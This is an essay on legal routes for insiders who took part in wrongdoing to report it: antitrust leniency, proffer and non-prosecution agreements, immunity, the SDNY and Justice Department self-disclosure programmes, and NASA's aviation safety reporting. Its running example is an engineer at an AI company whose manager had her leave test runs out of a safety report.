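If Ana's company wins Type A leniency, the Division won't charge any current director, officer or employee who cooperates fully, so Ana doesn't have to negotiate anything. In the collection *25 Years of Leniency* (Competition Policy International, 2019), the defence lawyer Tara Reinhart points out that even the most culpable employees avoid prosecution, whereas in other white-collar cases they are usually dismissed and prosecuted when their company reports itself. Under Type B, the staff have no guarantee. Each must admit their own wrongdoing, and the Division decides whether to protect them.

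Former employees have less protection. The 1999 speech gives the example of a vice-president who rigged bids. His company forces him to resign, keeps paying him under his contract, and then applies for leniency while asking the Division to leave him out. If he no longer has an office or real duties, the Division treats him as a former employee, whom it may protect but doesn't have to. If he had left shortly after the company received its conditional letter, he would have kept his protection. An employee may therefore face prison because of when the company arranged his departure, which he may have had no say in.

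An employee who expects this can go to the Division first. *Requirements of the Individual Leniency Program*, a chapter of a practitioners' handbook, states that the individual policy "intentionally creates potential friction" between a company and its culpable employees. Once Ana reports, her company can no longer get Type A leniency, so it has a reason to report quickly as soon as it suspects that someone like her is talking to a lawyer.

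If Ana goes alone, her protection no longer depends on whether her employer tells the truth, but it covers only her. For protection against dismissal, she has to rely on a separate federal statute, the Criminal Antitrust Anti-Retaliation Act of 2020, which forbids employers to punish staff for reporting criminal antitrust offences. The Act does not protect anyone who planned and initiated the violation.

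The conditional letter binds only the Antitrust Division, so other prosecutors remain free to act in either case. Hammond said that since 1978 no other agency had prosecuted a leniency applicant for conduct integral to the cartel, such as mailing out the agreed prices. But an applicant who committed a separate crime, such as bribing foreign officials to support the cartel, would have to settle that with the prosecutors responsible for bribery.

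Butler and Bell, in *Don't Slice the Gordian Knot*, describe another danger for employees. An employee's lawyer may give the Division a damaging account of what the client did, and the company may then lose its conditional leniency before the client is interviewed. If outsiders can then obtain the account, the employee has to worry about state prosecutors. Butler and Bell cite Christopher Davidge, the former chief executive of Christie's, as an example of how cautious people remain. Christie's had received leniency for reporting that it fixed prices with Sotheby's, and its agreement covered him. He still invoked his right against self-incrimination when private litigants wanted to know what his handwritten notes meant.

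If a company granted leniency cooperates with victims who sue, it owes only the actual damage it caused instead of three times that amount, and it isn't liable for the other cartel members' shares.

### The judgements that remain

Even with published conditions, somebody at the Division has to decide whether Ana told everything, and she may honestly have forgotten a meeting. A company has even more trouble giving a complete account, because it has to find out what its staff did. Reinhart describes employees who confirm only what is already in the phone logs. She is writing about companies that applied too late to get leniency for one product and seek it for a cartel in another, which also earns them a discount on the fine for the first. If the Division later discovers a product that such a company missed, it may withdraw the benefits and ask for a heavier sentence.

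The ringleader exclusion, which denies leniency to those who led or originated the wrongdoing or coerced others into it, could be read just as broadly, but the Division interprets it narrowly. The 1993 policy excluded "the" leader, which the Division takes to mean a single leader, so if two companies led the cartel together, either may qualify. Hammond added that a company isn't excluded merely for being the largest in the industry. This reading lets some people who deserve punishment qualify, but it also reassures the many applicants who helped run the cartel and would otherwise fear being labeled ringleaders after they confess.

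In April 2022, the U.S. Department of Justice's Antitrust Division began requiring companies seeking leniency to report the offence promptly after discovering it. The earlier policy had already required them to stop taking part promptly upon discovery, as JD Supra explains. The Department's *Antitrust Division Updates Its Leniency Policy and Issues Revised Plain Language Answers* also announced a duty to take measures against reoffending. Jonathan Kanter, who then led the Division, said that a company that "sits on its hands hoping it goes unnoticed does not deserve leniency".

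His reasoning is easy to accept, since customers keep overpaying while a company hesitates. But the rule can hurt an insider who warns her company. The Division's older guidance dated a company's discovery from when its board or its lawyers first learned of the conduct. On that reading, the company's time to report starts when an employee warns its lawyers, and the policy doesn't say how many days it has. If the lawyers take too long, the company may lose leniency, and with it the automatic protection of its staff, including the employee who warned them. She could still apply alone, as long as nobody else had reported by then.

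The 2022 revision also moved the policy into the public manual for prosecutors. Price and Burnham (2022), in *Antitrust Division Updates Enhancing Accessibility*, present this partly as a sign that the changes are enduring. The department can still rewrite the policy, which Congress has not enacted. In March 2026 the department replaced nearly all its other policies on corporate self-reporting with a single one but kept the antitrust leniency policy, according to Mondaq's *U.S. DOJ Releases New Uniform Corporate Enforcement Policy*.

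Lawyers disagreed about how far to trust the new department-wide policy. Mondaq's *Let's Make A Deal* argues that companies may doubt the policy's promises because the department has investigated political opponents and appeared to favour politically aligned firms. If companies come to doubt the antitrust programme too, it could become less effective even though its rules haven't changed.

### The Stolt-Nielsen case

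The one revocation concerned Stolt-Nielsen, a shipping company whose tankers carry liquid chemicals. Paul O'Brien, the general counsel of its tanker business, learned in early 2002 that the company was dividing up customers with its rivals, and he resigned that March. In November the *Wall Street Journal* reported his claim that he had left because the company would not stop. Stolt-Nielsen's lawyer soon asked the Division for leniency.

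The two sides signed a conditional agreement on 15 January 2003. Stolt-Nielsen stated in the agreement that it had taken prompt and effective action to end its part in the cartel upon discovering it. The Division promised not to prosecute the company, or staff who cooperated, for acts before the date of the agreement. Stolt-Nielsen then supplied documents and witnesses. Two rivals, Odfjell and Jo Tankers, pleaded guilty and paid $62 million in fines between them, and several of their executives went to prison.

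Within months the Division came to believe that Stolt-Nielsen had carried on colluding after March 2002. It suspected that Richard Wingfield, a senior manager, had kept up his dealings with rivals until that autumn. It suspended the agreement in April 2003, charged Wingfield in June, and revoked the company's leniency in March 2004. By then it had received much of the evidence it wanted. To the company, this looked very much like a broken promise at step 4. The Division answered that Stolt-Nielsen had obtained the promise with a false statement.

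Stolt-Nielsen asked a federal court in Philadelphia to stop the Division from indicting it. Judge Timothy Savage did so in January 2005, finding that the company had kept its side of the agreement. The Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit reversed his decision in March 2006 because, under the separation of powers, a court generally may not forbid prosecutors to seek an indictment. Stolt-Nielsen could use the agreement as a defence after being charged. The appeals court did not decide whether the company had broken the agreement, and the Supreme Court declined to take the case.

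In September 2006 a grand jury indicted the company, Wingfield, and Samuel Cooperman, the tanker business's former chairman. Another trial judge, Bruce Kauffman, heard the evidence and dismissed the indictment against all of them on 29 November 2007. He required the government to prove that Stolt-Nielsen had materially breached the agreement, and concluded that the government had not done so. After O'Brien's warning, the company had issued a new antitrust policy and taken other steps to stop the collusion. The agreement gave no date by which the conduct had to have ended, although the Division could have written one in. The government did not appeal.

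An insider can take some comfort from this result, since the courts treated a leniency agreement as binding and a judge dismissed the charges that violated it. But no court held that the Division may never revoke leniency, and an applicant that had lied about when it stopped the illegal conduct could expect to lose. Kauffman's ruling also came from a trial court, so other judges are free to reject it, and the only appellate ruling went against the company.

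Getting the promise enforced also took almost five years from the signing of the agreement, and the defendants were under indictment for the last fourteen months. A large shipping company can pay lawyers for that long, but a sales manager probably can't. In the earlier inequality, a court that enforces the promise only after indictment lowers c, the chance of conviction after a broken promise, but doesn't raise k. A lower c helps an insider a lot, but the inequality leaves out the strain of living under a criminal charge until the court rules.

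### How the Division rewrote its letters

In November 2008, a year after the dismissal, the Division issued new model letters. Hammond maintained that they changed nothing and only removed perceived ambiguities. Set beside the 1999 model, however, they deal with several of the points on which Stolt-Nielsen had fought:

- **Burden of proof.** The applicant now agrees that it must prove its own eligibility, including the truth of what it said about ending its part in the cartel. Kauffman had required the government to prove a breach.
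- **Court review.** The applicant agrees not to challenge a revocation in court until prosecutors have charged it, which writes the Third Circuit's result into the contract.
- **Dates.** If an applicant waited a long time between discovering the offence and reporting it, the Division may protect it only up to the day it says it stopped.
- **Notice.** Before revoking a company's leniency, the Division must warn its lawyers and offer them a meeting. Individuals get the same warning except in urgent circumstances, such as a risk of flight. The old model had provided only that the Division could revoke if it determined "at any time" that the company had broken the agreement.

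On balance the changes favour the Division. An applicant can now see more clearly how it might lose leniency, and it gets some form of hearing, but it has given up arguments that might have succeeded. Hammond replied that the applicant surrenders nothing, because no defendant has a right to have a court review an indictment before it is issued. He seems right about court review, but his claim is more doubtful for the burden of proof, because under the new wording the applicant loses when the evidence is evenly balanced.

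Under the letters, employees also lose their protection if the Division revokes the company's leniency, because the revocation voids the letter. Hammond said that the Division would use its prosecutorial discretion not to prosecute employees who had fully cooperated and weren't to blame for the revocation, so these employees would again be relying on the Division's reputation. The Division can also withdraw protection from an individual who caused the company to lose its eligibility, obstructed the investigation, or continued to take part in the cartel after the company had told them to stop.

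### The European Commission and national rules

The European Commission can fine companies for taking part in cartels but can't punish their employees. Under its 2006 leniency notice, the first company to qualify avoids the entire fine, which can be up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. Later applicants can earn reductions if they add significant evidence: 30 to 50% for the first of them, 20 to 30% for the next, and up to 20% for the rest. A company that led the cartel can get full immunity, as long as it didn't coerce others.

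The notice also gives a company more room to test the offer than the American marker does. A company may describe its evidence in hypothetical terms, with a detailed list and edited copies of documents, and withhold its name until later. It must still identify the product, the territory and the duration of the cartel. The Commission then says whether evidence of that kind would meet the conditions.

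In Competition Policy International's collection, the economists Motchenkova and Spagnolo judge that the American design deters better and makes it easier for victims to recover their losses. The European design brings in more evidence because it gives several cartel members a reason to confess, but it does so by lowering fines. They also question how much the European design deters without criminal sanctions.

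A company could once win immunity from the European Commission while its managers still faced national penalties. Germany, for instance, treats bid rigging as a crime. A 2019 EU directive required member states to protect the current and former directors, managers and other staff of a company that applies for immunity, provided that they cooperate with the authority and that the company applied before they learned of the proceedings. In criminal cases, a state may instead let its authorities reduce the penalty, or waive it if the person's help outweighs the interest in prosecuting them. The directive protects former staff better than the American policy does. But the protection depends on the employer's application, so it doesn't cover someone like Ana who reports on her own.

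In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority can issue a no-action letter to an individual. A statute then bars prosecution of that person for the cartel offence in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, except in circumstances the letter specifies. This immunity is statutory, whereas an American applicant has an agreement with one division of the Justice Department.

### What the model needs in order to work

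Antitrust leniency depends on a clearly defined offence. Under American law, an agreement between competitors to fix prices is a crime even if the prices were reasonable, so Ana knows what she would be confessing to. A company generally doesn't qualify if it says only that somebody might infer an agreement from its conduct and can't produce an employee who admits to one. If the Division concludes that an applicant committed no crime, it says so in writing and grants no leniency, because none is needed. Nora could use a similar offer for her false safety report, but not in the version of her case where no law required a report.

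The model also needs several offenders who can report one another. A cartel consists of separate companies, none of which controls the others' files or staff, and any of them could go to the Division at any time. The Division can give one immunity and still prosecute the rest. If one company hides a bad test result, there may be no rival that could report it first and nobody else to convict but its own employees. The race to report then has to happen among those employees, who share a manager and a legal department and may be few in number. If only Nora and her manager know why the 4 runs are missing, and the manager gave the order, he may be excluded from leniency as the ringleader, so Nora has little reason to fear that he will confess first.

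Large penalties matter as well. The Division typically seeks prison terms for individuals convicted of antitrust crimes, and it calls individual criminal sanctions its most effective deterrent. Avoiding prison is worth a lot to Ana, even after she accounts for losing her job and her friends in the industry. If a regulator can only fine an engineer a few thousand dollars, a promise to waive the fine will hardly affect whether she reports.

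## Negotiating for one person: hypothetical questions, proffers and non-prosecution agreements

The antitrust programme covers only cartels. For most other federal crimes, an American insider who took part needs a tailored promise, and a lawyer has to negotiate it. Suppose Nora hires one. The lawyer tries to learn what a deal would look like before the prosecutor can identify her, and then discloses a little more at each stage in return for a little more protection. Prosecutors may skip or merge stages, but a full negotiation runs roughly like this:

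| Stage | What the prosecutor learns | What protects Nora | What the prosecutor may still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous hypothetical question | The kind of offence, perhaps the industry | Her anonymity and her lawyer's duty of confidence | Refuse to answer, change the answer later, or look into the industry |
| Lawyer's proffer | The outline of her evidence, and often her name | The words are her lawyer's, under any ground rules the two sides agree | Follow every lead, or turn her away |
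| Proffer agreement | Who she is, and that she will talk | Written limits on the use of what she is about to say | Whatever the exceptions in the agreement allow |
| Interview | Her full account | The same written limits | Follow leads, charge her on other evidence, and prosecute any lie |
| Non-prosecution agreement | Anything still missing, including her testimony | A written promise not to charge her for stated conduct | Cancel the promise if she lies or stops cooperating |
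| Refusal | Nothing more | The limits in the proffer agreement | Investigate and charge her |

### From an anonymous question to an interview

At the start, the lawyer might ask what the office would do for an engineer who signed a false report to a federal regulator because her manager wanted her to. The prosecutor might reply that he would consider an agreement. That reply doesn't commit him to anything, and it applies only to facts like those in the question. A more precise question would get a more useful answer, but it would also make Nora easier to identify. Few companies train models advanced enough to need a safety report, so once the lawyer mentions test results, the prosecutor can narrow her employer down to a handful of companies.

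The US Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York (SDNY), which handles federal cases in Manhattan and several nearby counties, says in its answers to common questions that insiders or their lawyers may first contact it without giving a name. The office will need the name before it can decide whether the insider qualifies for a non-prosecution agreement.

If the first reply is encouraging, the lawyer makes a proffer, describing the missing runs and Nora's conversation with her manager. Nora herself has still said nothing that a prosecutor could quote against her at trial, but a careful lawyer gets the prosecutor to agree, before making the proffer, not to treat the description as her admission. The prosecutor can still send investigators to get the logs.

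The economist Rasmusen (1997) distinguishes bargaining over a penalty from bargaining over cooperation in *Mezzanatto and the Economics of Self Incrimination*. A defendant who knows nothing useful about anyone else can bargain only over the penalty, and the lawyer can settle that by telephone. Nora is offering evidence against her manager, so the prosecutor wants to question her in person and judge whether a jury would believe her.

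She therefore signs a proffer agreement and sits for an interview. If she knowingly lies about anything important, she commits a new federal crime, so playing down her own part could leave her worse off than before. Afterwards the office may offer her a non-prosecution agreement. It may instead offer a cooperation agreement, which requires a guilty plea and leaves the sentence to a judge, or it may refuse any deal. The law firm Cadwalader (2024) explains that before 2024 SDNY had no stated guidance on which agreement an insider could expect.

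### What the proffer agreement leaves open

If the talks fail, Nora can't take back what she said, but Federal Rule of Evidence 410 gives her some protection even without a proffer agreement. It generally keeps a defendant's statements in plea discussions with a prosecutor from being used as evidence against her, and at least one court has applied it to discussions of immunity.

As Rasmusen explains, courts have read the rule as excluding only the statements themselves, so the government may still use them to find other evidence or plan its cross-examination. If Nora mentions that her manager discussed the omission in text messages, the prosecutor can obtain the messages and use them against her. Her lawyer can ask the government to agree in writing not to use her statements in these ways, and a federal appeals court upheld such an agreement in 1990.

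Prosecutors also ask insiders to waive part of the rule before agreeing to meet them. A narrow waiver lets the prosecutor quote Nora's statements only to contradict her own testimony at trial. A broader one also lets him use them to rebut other evidence her side presents, and the broadest lets him use them for any purpose, including to prove her guilt from the start of the trial.

Gary Mezzanatto's case tested the narrow waiver. Police arrested him in a drugs case after another suspect agreed to help them and telephoned him. Two months later, he and his lawyer asked to discuss cooperation. The prosecutor would talk only if Mezzanatto agreed that the prosecution could use his statements to contradict any different story he told at trial. He agreed, but the prosecutor caught him in a lie and ended the meeting. When Mezzanatto later testified in his own defence, the prosecutor confronted him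 with what he had said at the meeting. The court sentenced him to 170 months in prison.

In *United States v. Mezzanatto* (1995), the Supreme Court upheld the waiver by seven votes to two. Three of the seven said their decision covered only statements that contradict the defendant's own testimony. Several federal appeals courts have since accepted broader waivers. In 2005, the appeals court that covers New York held that a defence lawyer's factual claims in an opening statement can be enough to let the prosecutor introduce the proffer. After a failed interview under such a waiver, Nora's lawyer could hardly tell a jury that she had thought the safety report was true.

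### Why a truthful witness might want the waiver

Rasmusen argues that a waiver can benefit the person who signs it. He points out that a witness, like a prosecutor, can go back on a deal, by accepting leniency first and then refusing to testify. Courts can fairly easily hold a prosecutor to a specific promise. It is harder for them to decide whether a witness has really cooperated, and the rule against trying a person twice for the same offence makes it harder to take back a lenient sentence.

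*Ricketts v. Adamson* (1987) illustrates the difficulty. Adamson pleaded guilty to second-degree murder and testified against two accomplices in return for a shorter sentence. Their convictions were later overturned, and he refused to testify at the retrial unless the state released him afterwards. The state cancelled the deal and charged him with first-degree murder. He then offered to testify, but the state refused the offer and won a death sentence. The Supreme Court upheld the prosecution.

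Prosecutors therefore prefer the witness to perform first, and they want some assurance that she will do so honestly. Rasmusen compares the waiver to a deposit, which a person without a reputation hands to someone with a reputation to protect and gets back after keeping her side of the bargain. Nora has no record as a witness, whereas a prosecutor's office deals with defence lawyers all the time, so it has a reputation to protect. By signing the waiver, she gives the office something to use against her if she backs out. She would prefer a deal without the waiver, but the prosecutor might not offer one.

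The waiver also gives her a reason to tell the truth in the interview. Suppose that the talks fail and her case goes to trial. Let L be the extra punishment she would face because she had told the truth under a waiver, W the extra punishment if the prosecutor had caught her lying, and q the chance of his catching her. She does better to tell the truth if

L < qW

If L is 10 months and W is 40, the prosecutor needs more than a 1 in 4 chance of detecting a lie. Without a waiver, neither a true nor a false answer adds to the witness's punishment in this model, so the prosecutor learns less about her honesty from her willingness to talk. A truthful witness gains from the waiver because the prosecutor can believe her more readily and offer more for her evidence. He can also tell a jury that she loses her deal if she lies.

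Mezzanatto's lawyers objected that waivers also hurt people who make honest mistakes. Rasmusen replies that a witness who can't give an accurate account even with her freedom at stake is of little use to the government. That explains why a prosecutor would turn her away, but it doesn't reduce the risk for an insider with an imperfect memory.

Justice Souter, dissenting in Mezzanatto's case, expected prosecutors to use their stronger position to demand ever broader waivers, until only the desperate would negotiate. The majority trusted the two sides to bargain. A dissenting judge in the lower court had argued that prosecutors would stop asking for waivers that lost them too many deals.

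That check works better for people the police have already arrested, such as Mezzanatto. If they refuse to talk, the prosecutor at least knows that he has lost a deal. If Nora stays silent, he will never know that she considered coming forward. A waiver also makes her statements easier to use against her, so she needs a more reliable promise before she speaks. A waiver can therefore make an insider who has already come forward more believable but discourage others from coming forward.

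### Immunity for the words or for the offence

Nora's lawyer would most want transactional immunity, which bars prosecution for the conduct her testimony describes. If her manager later produced an email proving she knew the safety report was false, the prosecutor still couldn't charge her for that conduct. Use immunity only stops him from using her statements against her. Its stronger form, use and derivative use immunity, also stops him from using evidence that her statements led him to. Under either form, he could still charge her if the manager had sent him the email before she spoke.

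A non-prosecution agreement works much like transactional immunity for the conduct it names, but it is a contract, and Nora can lose its protection by breaking its terms. Court-ordered immunity, under a 1970 federal statute, covers only use and derivative use. A US attorney who thinks a reluctant witness's testimony is necessary to the public interest can ask a judge for an order, with approval from a senior Justice Department official. The judge must grant a request that meets the statute's requirements. The witness must then testify or risk jail for contempt. The order protects her in any criminal case except one for perjury, false statements or disobeying the order.

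In *Kastigar v. United States* (1972), two men refused to testify to a grand jury despite an order that barred direct and derivative use of their testimony against them. They argued that the Constitution entitled them to transactional immunity, but the Supreme Court disagreed by five votes to two. The majority reasoned that the right against self-incrimination protects people from being convicted with their own words, and that a ban on direct and derivative use protects them as well as silence would. If the government later prosecutes the witness, it must prove that its evidence came from "a legitimate source wholly independent of the compelled testimony".

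Justice Marshall doubted in his dissent that this burden would be enough, because only the government knows how it obtained its evidence, and even an honest prosecutor may not know where an investigator got an idea. But the burden can be heavy in practice. Oliver North, a White House aide in the Iran-Contra affair, testified to Congress on national television in 1987 under an immunity order. A jury convicted him on three counts in 1989. An appeals court set the convictions aside the next year because the trial judge had not made sure that witnesses' evidence was unaffected by his testimony to Congress, and the prosecutor eventually dropped the case.

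Prosecutors can reduce the problem by sealing a record of their evidence before the witness speaks. For Nora, the record would protect the government's existing case and show how little evidence it had. If it had none, use and derivative use immunity would protect her almost as well as transactional immunity, unless someone else came forward later.

The statute partly solves the disclosure problem, because the judge makes the order before the witness testifies, and the order restrains state as well as federal prosecutors. But Nora can't apply for the order herself. A prosecutor has to want her testimony enough to request it, and will usually expect a proffer first. The *Kastigar* rule doesn't cover that proffer, because she makes it voluntarily. Her only protections at that stage are Rule 410 and whatever her lawyer negotiated.

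### Two programmes with published terms

In January 2024, federal prosecutors at SDNY published terms for individuals who had taken part in crimes. According to NYU's *SDNY Announces Whistleblower Pilot Program to Incentivize Self-Disclosure of Financial Fraud*, this was the first Justice Department programme outside the Antitrust Division to focus on self-reporting by individuals. The department's Criminal Division, which prosecutes fraud and corruption nationwide, published its own terms in April.

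SDNY's revised terms, which took effect in January 2025, cover more offences but exclude more people (SDNY, 2025). The Justice Department's Criminal Division set out its terms in *The Criminal Division's Pilot Program on Voluntary Self-Disclosures for Individuals* (2024).

| | SDNY, January 2025 terms | Justice Department Criminal Division, April 2024 terms |
|---|---|---|
| Offences | Fraud, failures of corporate control and harm to market integrity; theft of intellectual property; state or local bribery and fraud on public funds; obstruction, perjury and false statements; health care fraud; money laundering | Crimes by or through financial institutions; harm to market integrity; foreign bribery; health care fraud; fraud in federal contracts; bribery of domestic officials |
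| Originality | The misconduct is not public, and no part of the Justice Department knows of it | The information is not public, and no part of the Justice Department has it |
| Timing | Before any government inquiry or imminent threat of exposure | The same |
| Cooperation | Full disclosure of crimes she joined or knows of; substantial help against someone at least as culpable | The same, including undercover work if investigators ask for it |
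| Repayment | Forfeit the proceeds and repay victims, in line with her role | Give up any profit and compensate victims |
| Excluded people | The head of the organisation, its finance chief and whoever controls its operations; anyone who led or originated the crime; many public officials | Chief executives and finance chiefs; the organiser or leader; public officials |

Both programmes also exclude people with a felony conviction or any conviction for dishonesty, and those whose crimes involved violence, terrorism or certain sex offences.

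Nora would have a reasonable case at SDNY, if its prosecutors had jurisdiction, because she and her manager made a false statement to a federal regulator and she can testify against someone more culpable. The earlier text, in effect from February 2024 (SDNY, 2024), did not list false statements separately, so she would have had to argue that the safety report was a fraud or a failure of corporate control. It also did not exclude people who had originated the scheme, whereas the current terms could exclude Nora if she first suggested leaving out the 4 runs.

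The Criminal Division's list fits her case less well because it doesn't include false safety reports. She might still qualify if the company had also used the report to deceive investors or win a federal contract.

Both documents sound like firm promises. The Criminal Division says an eligible person "will receive" an agreement, and SDNY says it "will enter into" one. If someone misses a condition, SDNY's prosecutors "may" still consider an agreement, with a supervisor's approval, after weighing factors such as the person's role and criminal history and whether a civil penalty would be enough. The Criminal Division has similar discretion.

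If Nora meets every condition, "will" is the better word for her, because a prosecutor who refuses has to find a condition she failed. But SDNY decides in its "sole discretion" whether she met them, and both documents state that they create no enforceable rights. Perry, Rimon and colleagues (2024) point out in *Calling (Some but Not All) Whistleblowers*, their critique of the original version, that an insider may not know whether the office has already heard about the misconduct. She may also struggle, they add, to give a complete account of every crime prosecutors might attribute to her.

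As in the antitrust programme, Nora would lose the automatic offer if a bystander such as Sam sent in a tip first, and the promise to her would change from "will" to "may". An antitrust marker would at least let her check for this before she gave details.

An insider still has to go through a proffer under the published terms. SDNY accepts information through a lawyer's proffer or a proffer agreement while a committee of senior prosecutors considers whether she qualifies. It promises a reply only to people who appear eligible or whom the committee wants to consider under the discretionary terms. Someone who gets no reply will therefore have disclosed a good deal without receiving any promise in return.

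### Whether the programmes are still open

SDNY's programme page was still online in June 2026, unchanged since January 2025, and there is no sign that the office has withdrawn its offer. The Criminal Division's position is less certain. The Justice Department's *Criminal Division Pilot Program On Voluntary Self-Disclosures For Individuals* (2024) was online in January 2026 and still offered "mandatory NPAs" (non-prosecution agreements). But the department has archived *Criminal Division's Voluntary Self-Disclosures Pilot Program for Individuals*, the post in which Argentieri, then the division's head, urged employees to "call us before we call you". In late 2026, a lawyer would want the division to confirm that its offer stands before relying on it.

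Neither office appears to have published any results, although the Criminal Division said in 2024 that it would collect anonymised statistics to decide whether to continue the pilot. Nora's lawyer can't look up how many people applied, how many received an agreement, or how many were later charged. Without a record like the Antitrust Division's, an insider has to rely on the office's reputation and what her lawyer has seen in other cases. In one National Law Review analysis, lawyers found it uncertain when coming forward to SDNY would make sense for anyone.

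The Justice Department may yet make another offer to participants. On 1 October 2026, the head of its new National Fraud Enforcement Division told the division's leaders to design incentives for whistleblowers, including those who had taken part in the crime, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Issues Corporate Enforcement Directive* (2026). The Justice Department (2026) announced the first result on 20 October, a reward of $10,000 to $30,000 for tips that lead to charges over health care fraud or fraud on certain government programmes. The rules in its *Whistleblower Rewards Program* (2026) exclude anyone who actively participated, so someone in Nora's position would not qualify.

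### A faster promise to the employer

Companies can get a written promise much sooner. In February 2026, SDNY launched a programme for companies that report financial crimes. A qualifying company receives a conditional declination, a letter stating that the office won't prosecute if the company keeps to the terms. Mondaq's *SDNY's Announcement Confirms That Revised Voluntary Self-Disclosure Program Offers New Incentives* (2026) quotes SDNY as promising the letter "within two to three weeks" of the report. The company must then cooperate, put things right and repay its victims before the office makes the decision final. SDNY had already sent one such letter within a month of a company's disclosure.

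The law firm Covington (2026) notes that the company also pays no fine or forfeiture, only restitution, and that neither the seriousness of the crime nor the involvement of senior leaders disqualifies it. The company can qualify by reporting something the government already knows, as long as the company hasn't learned of an investigation, while an individual in the same position loses the automatic offer.

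The letter doesn't protect employees. To keep the leniency it was promised, the company must identify those involved, which Holland & Knight's *SDNY Formalizes New Corporate Self-Disclosure Policy* (2026) lists among the most challenging disclosures. Covington quotes a requirement to attribute facts to specific individuals where feasible. SDNY says it has charged executives and employees based on companies' reports and will continue to do so.

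Suppose Nora's company had told investors that the safety tests were clean, which would bring the case closer to the financial frauds the programme covers. On 1 March, Nora tells the company's lawyers what happened. They represent the company, not her, and they report it to SDNY on 10 March. By the end of the month, the company may have its letter, while the prosecutors have Nora's name and her account of the omission. If she contacts them then, her information is no longer new. SDNY's answers to common questions say that she wouldn't necessarily be disqualified, but she would probably depend on the office's discretion.

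Now suppose Nora goes to SDNY first. She may qualify for an agreement, and her company can still seek a declination if it reports promptly, even if it knows that a whistleblower has already contacted the government. National Law Review's *Firms May Avoid DOJ Prosecution With Voluntary Self-Reporting* (2026) describes a similar allowance in the Justice Department's wider policy, for companies that report within 120 days. The company may therefore lose little by reporting second, but Nora could lose her best chance of avoiding prosecution if she does.

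When SDNY opened its programme for individuals, National Law Review (2024) predicted a race between employees and companies. The February 2026 offer gives the company a faster route and more ways to qualify. A participant's lawyer now has good reason to tell her to say nothing to her employer until she has spoken to prosecutors. Her silence is bad for safety if only her employer could stop a dangerous release that week. A company that accepts a declination must also, for three years, report credible evidence or allegations of crimes by any of its employees, so her colleagues would have reason to be careful about what they admit internally.

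Prosecutors have a reason to leave employees out of a company's deal, since protecting the company and all its staff might leave nobody to charge. Argentieri wrote in 2024 that "we cannot put companies in jail". Antitrust prosecutors can protect an applicant's cooperating employees because they can still charge the other cartel members.

Nora may still have something to bargain with after the company reports, because its lawyers can't supply her testimony about the conversation with her manager.

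### Whom the promise binds

Nora also needs to know which prosecutors the promise covers and whether a court would enforce it. Two well-known cases show how much both can matter.

In 2005, Andrea Constand told police that the entertainer Bill Cosby had sexually assaulted her. Bruce Castor, the district attorney of Montgomery County, Pennsylvania, announced in a press release that he would not charge Cosby. Castor later said he had meant to rule out prosecution permanently, so that Cosby could no longer refuse to testify in a civil suit. Constand sued, and Cosby answered questions in four depositions, admitting he had obtained sedatives to give to women. Castor's successors charged Cosby in 2015 and used the depositions at trial, and a jury convicted him in 2018.

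In *Commonwealth v. Cosby* (2021), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court threw out the conviction and barred another trial, even though there was no signed non-prosecution agreement. The majority held that when a defendant gives up his right to silence in reliance on a prosecutor's unconditional promise, basic fairness requires the state to keep that promise. Two justices would have excluded the depositions but allowed a retrial. A third dissented because he read the press release as an ordinary decision not to charge for the time being.

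The decision suggests that an insider can sometimes enforce a promise she has acted on, even without a formal contract. But the court was interpreting one prosecutor's unusual announcement, and its ruling doesn't bind courts outside Pennsylvania. SDNY's policy is conditional and expressly creates no rights, so Nora would have a harder time arguing that she had reasonably relied on it. Enforcement also came late for Cosby, who had spent almost three years in prison by the time the court ruled.

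In 2007, the US Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Florida made a non-prosecution agreement with the financier Jeffrey Epstein, under which "the United States" would not charge his potential co-conspirators. Ghislaine Maxwell hadn't signed the agreement, but she could cite it when the US Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York charged her in 2020 with helping Epstein abuse girls. A jury convicted her the following year, and a judge sentenced her to 20 years in prison.

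In *United States v. Maxwell* (2024), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, rejected Maxwell's argument that the Florida agreement barred the New York prosecution. Under the court's precedents, an agreement binds only the US attorney's office that makes it, unless it affirmatively appears that the agreement reaches further. The court held that the words "the United States" were not enough to show this. Some other appeals courts have read similar words as binding the whole federal government. The Supreme Court declined to take the case in October 2025.

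If Nora signs an agreement with prosecutors in California and the company misled investors in New York, she needs to know whether SDNY has agreed to it too. Her lawyer should ask for the agreement to name every office it binds, or get separate promises from the others. With each extra office, more people hear her story before she is safe. Gibson Dunn lawyers, writing in Law360's *What DOJ Fraud Division Rule Resolves, And What It Doesn't*, expect that the new Fraud Division's overlapping responsibilities could lead several sets of prosecutors to investigate the same conduct.

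## Reporting to a third party first: aviation safety reports, anonymous tips and escrow

In all the arrangements described so far, the insider eventually reports to the office that could punish her. She could instead report to someone with no power to punish, who removes her name and passes on the rest. The regulator would then learn that 4 test runs are missing from a safety report, but not who reported this. American aviation has collected safety reports this way since 1976.

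### Why pilots would not confess to the regulator

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that another airline's crew had made the same mistake on the same approach six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. Their company warned its own pilots but had no way to warn pilots at other airlines.

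The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can fine pilots and suspend their licences, opened a reporting programme in spring 1975. It offered to waive disciplinary action against people who reported promptly and promised not to use their reports against them. Few people reported. Eisenbraun (1980), in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, traces their distrust to earlier dealings with the FAA. Aviation groups had helped the agency study near collisions and believed that it had manipulated or left out the data. From 1968 to 1971 the FAA had also run a scheme that gave a form of immunity to people who reported near collisions. It later revoked the immunity, reports dwindled, and it abandoned the scheme. Pilots therefore had good reason to doubt that the FAA would keep the promises it made in 1975.

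The FAA therefore asked NASA, a research agency with no power to punish pilots, to take over collecting the reports. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System opened on 15 April 1976, and witnesses defending it before Congress said that the number of reports rose about tenfold. The FAA had offered much the same waiver under both systems, so the change of recipient probably explains a good part of the increase. But the main pilots' and controllers' organisations, most of which had opposed the old system, had also agreed to recommend the new one.

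### What happens to a report

NASA's *General Aviation in Complex Airspace* (2026) includes a pilot's account of flying half a mile into restricted airspace at Monterey, California. The pilot had radioed for permission at least four times without an answer, tried to fly underneath the outer part of the zone, and lost track of where its core began. The pilot also complains that radio reception on that stretch of coast has been poor for years. Anyone at the FAA can read the account, but NASA has removed the pilot's name.

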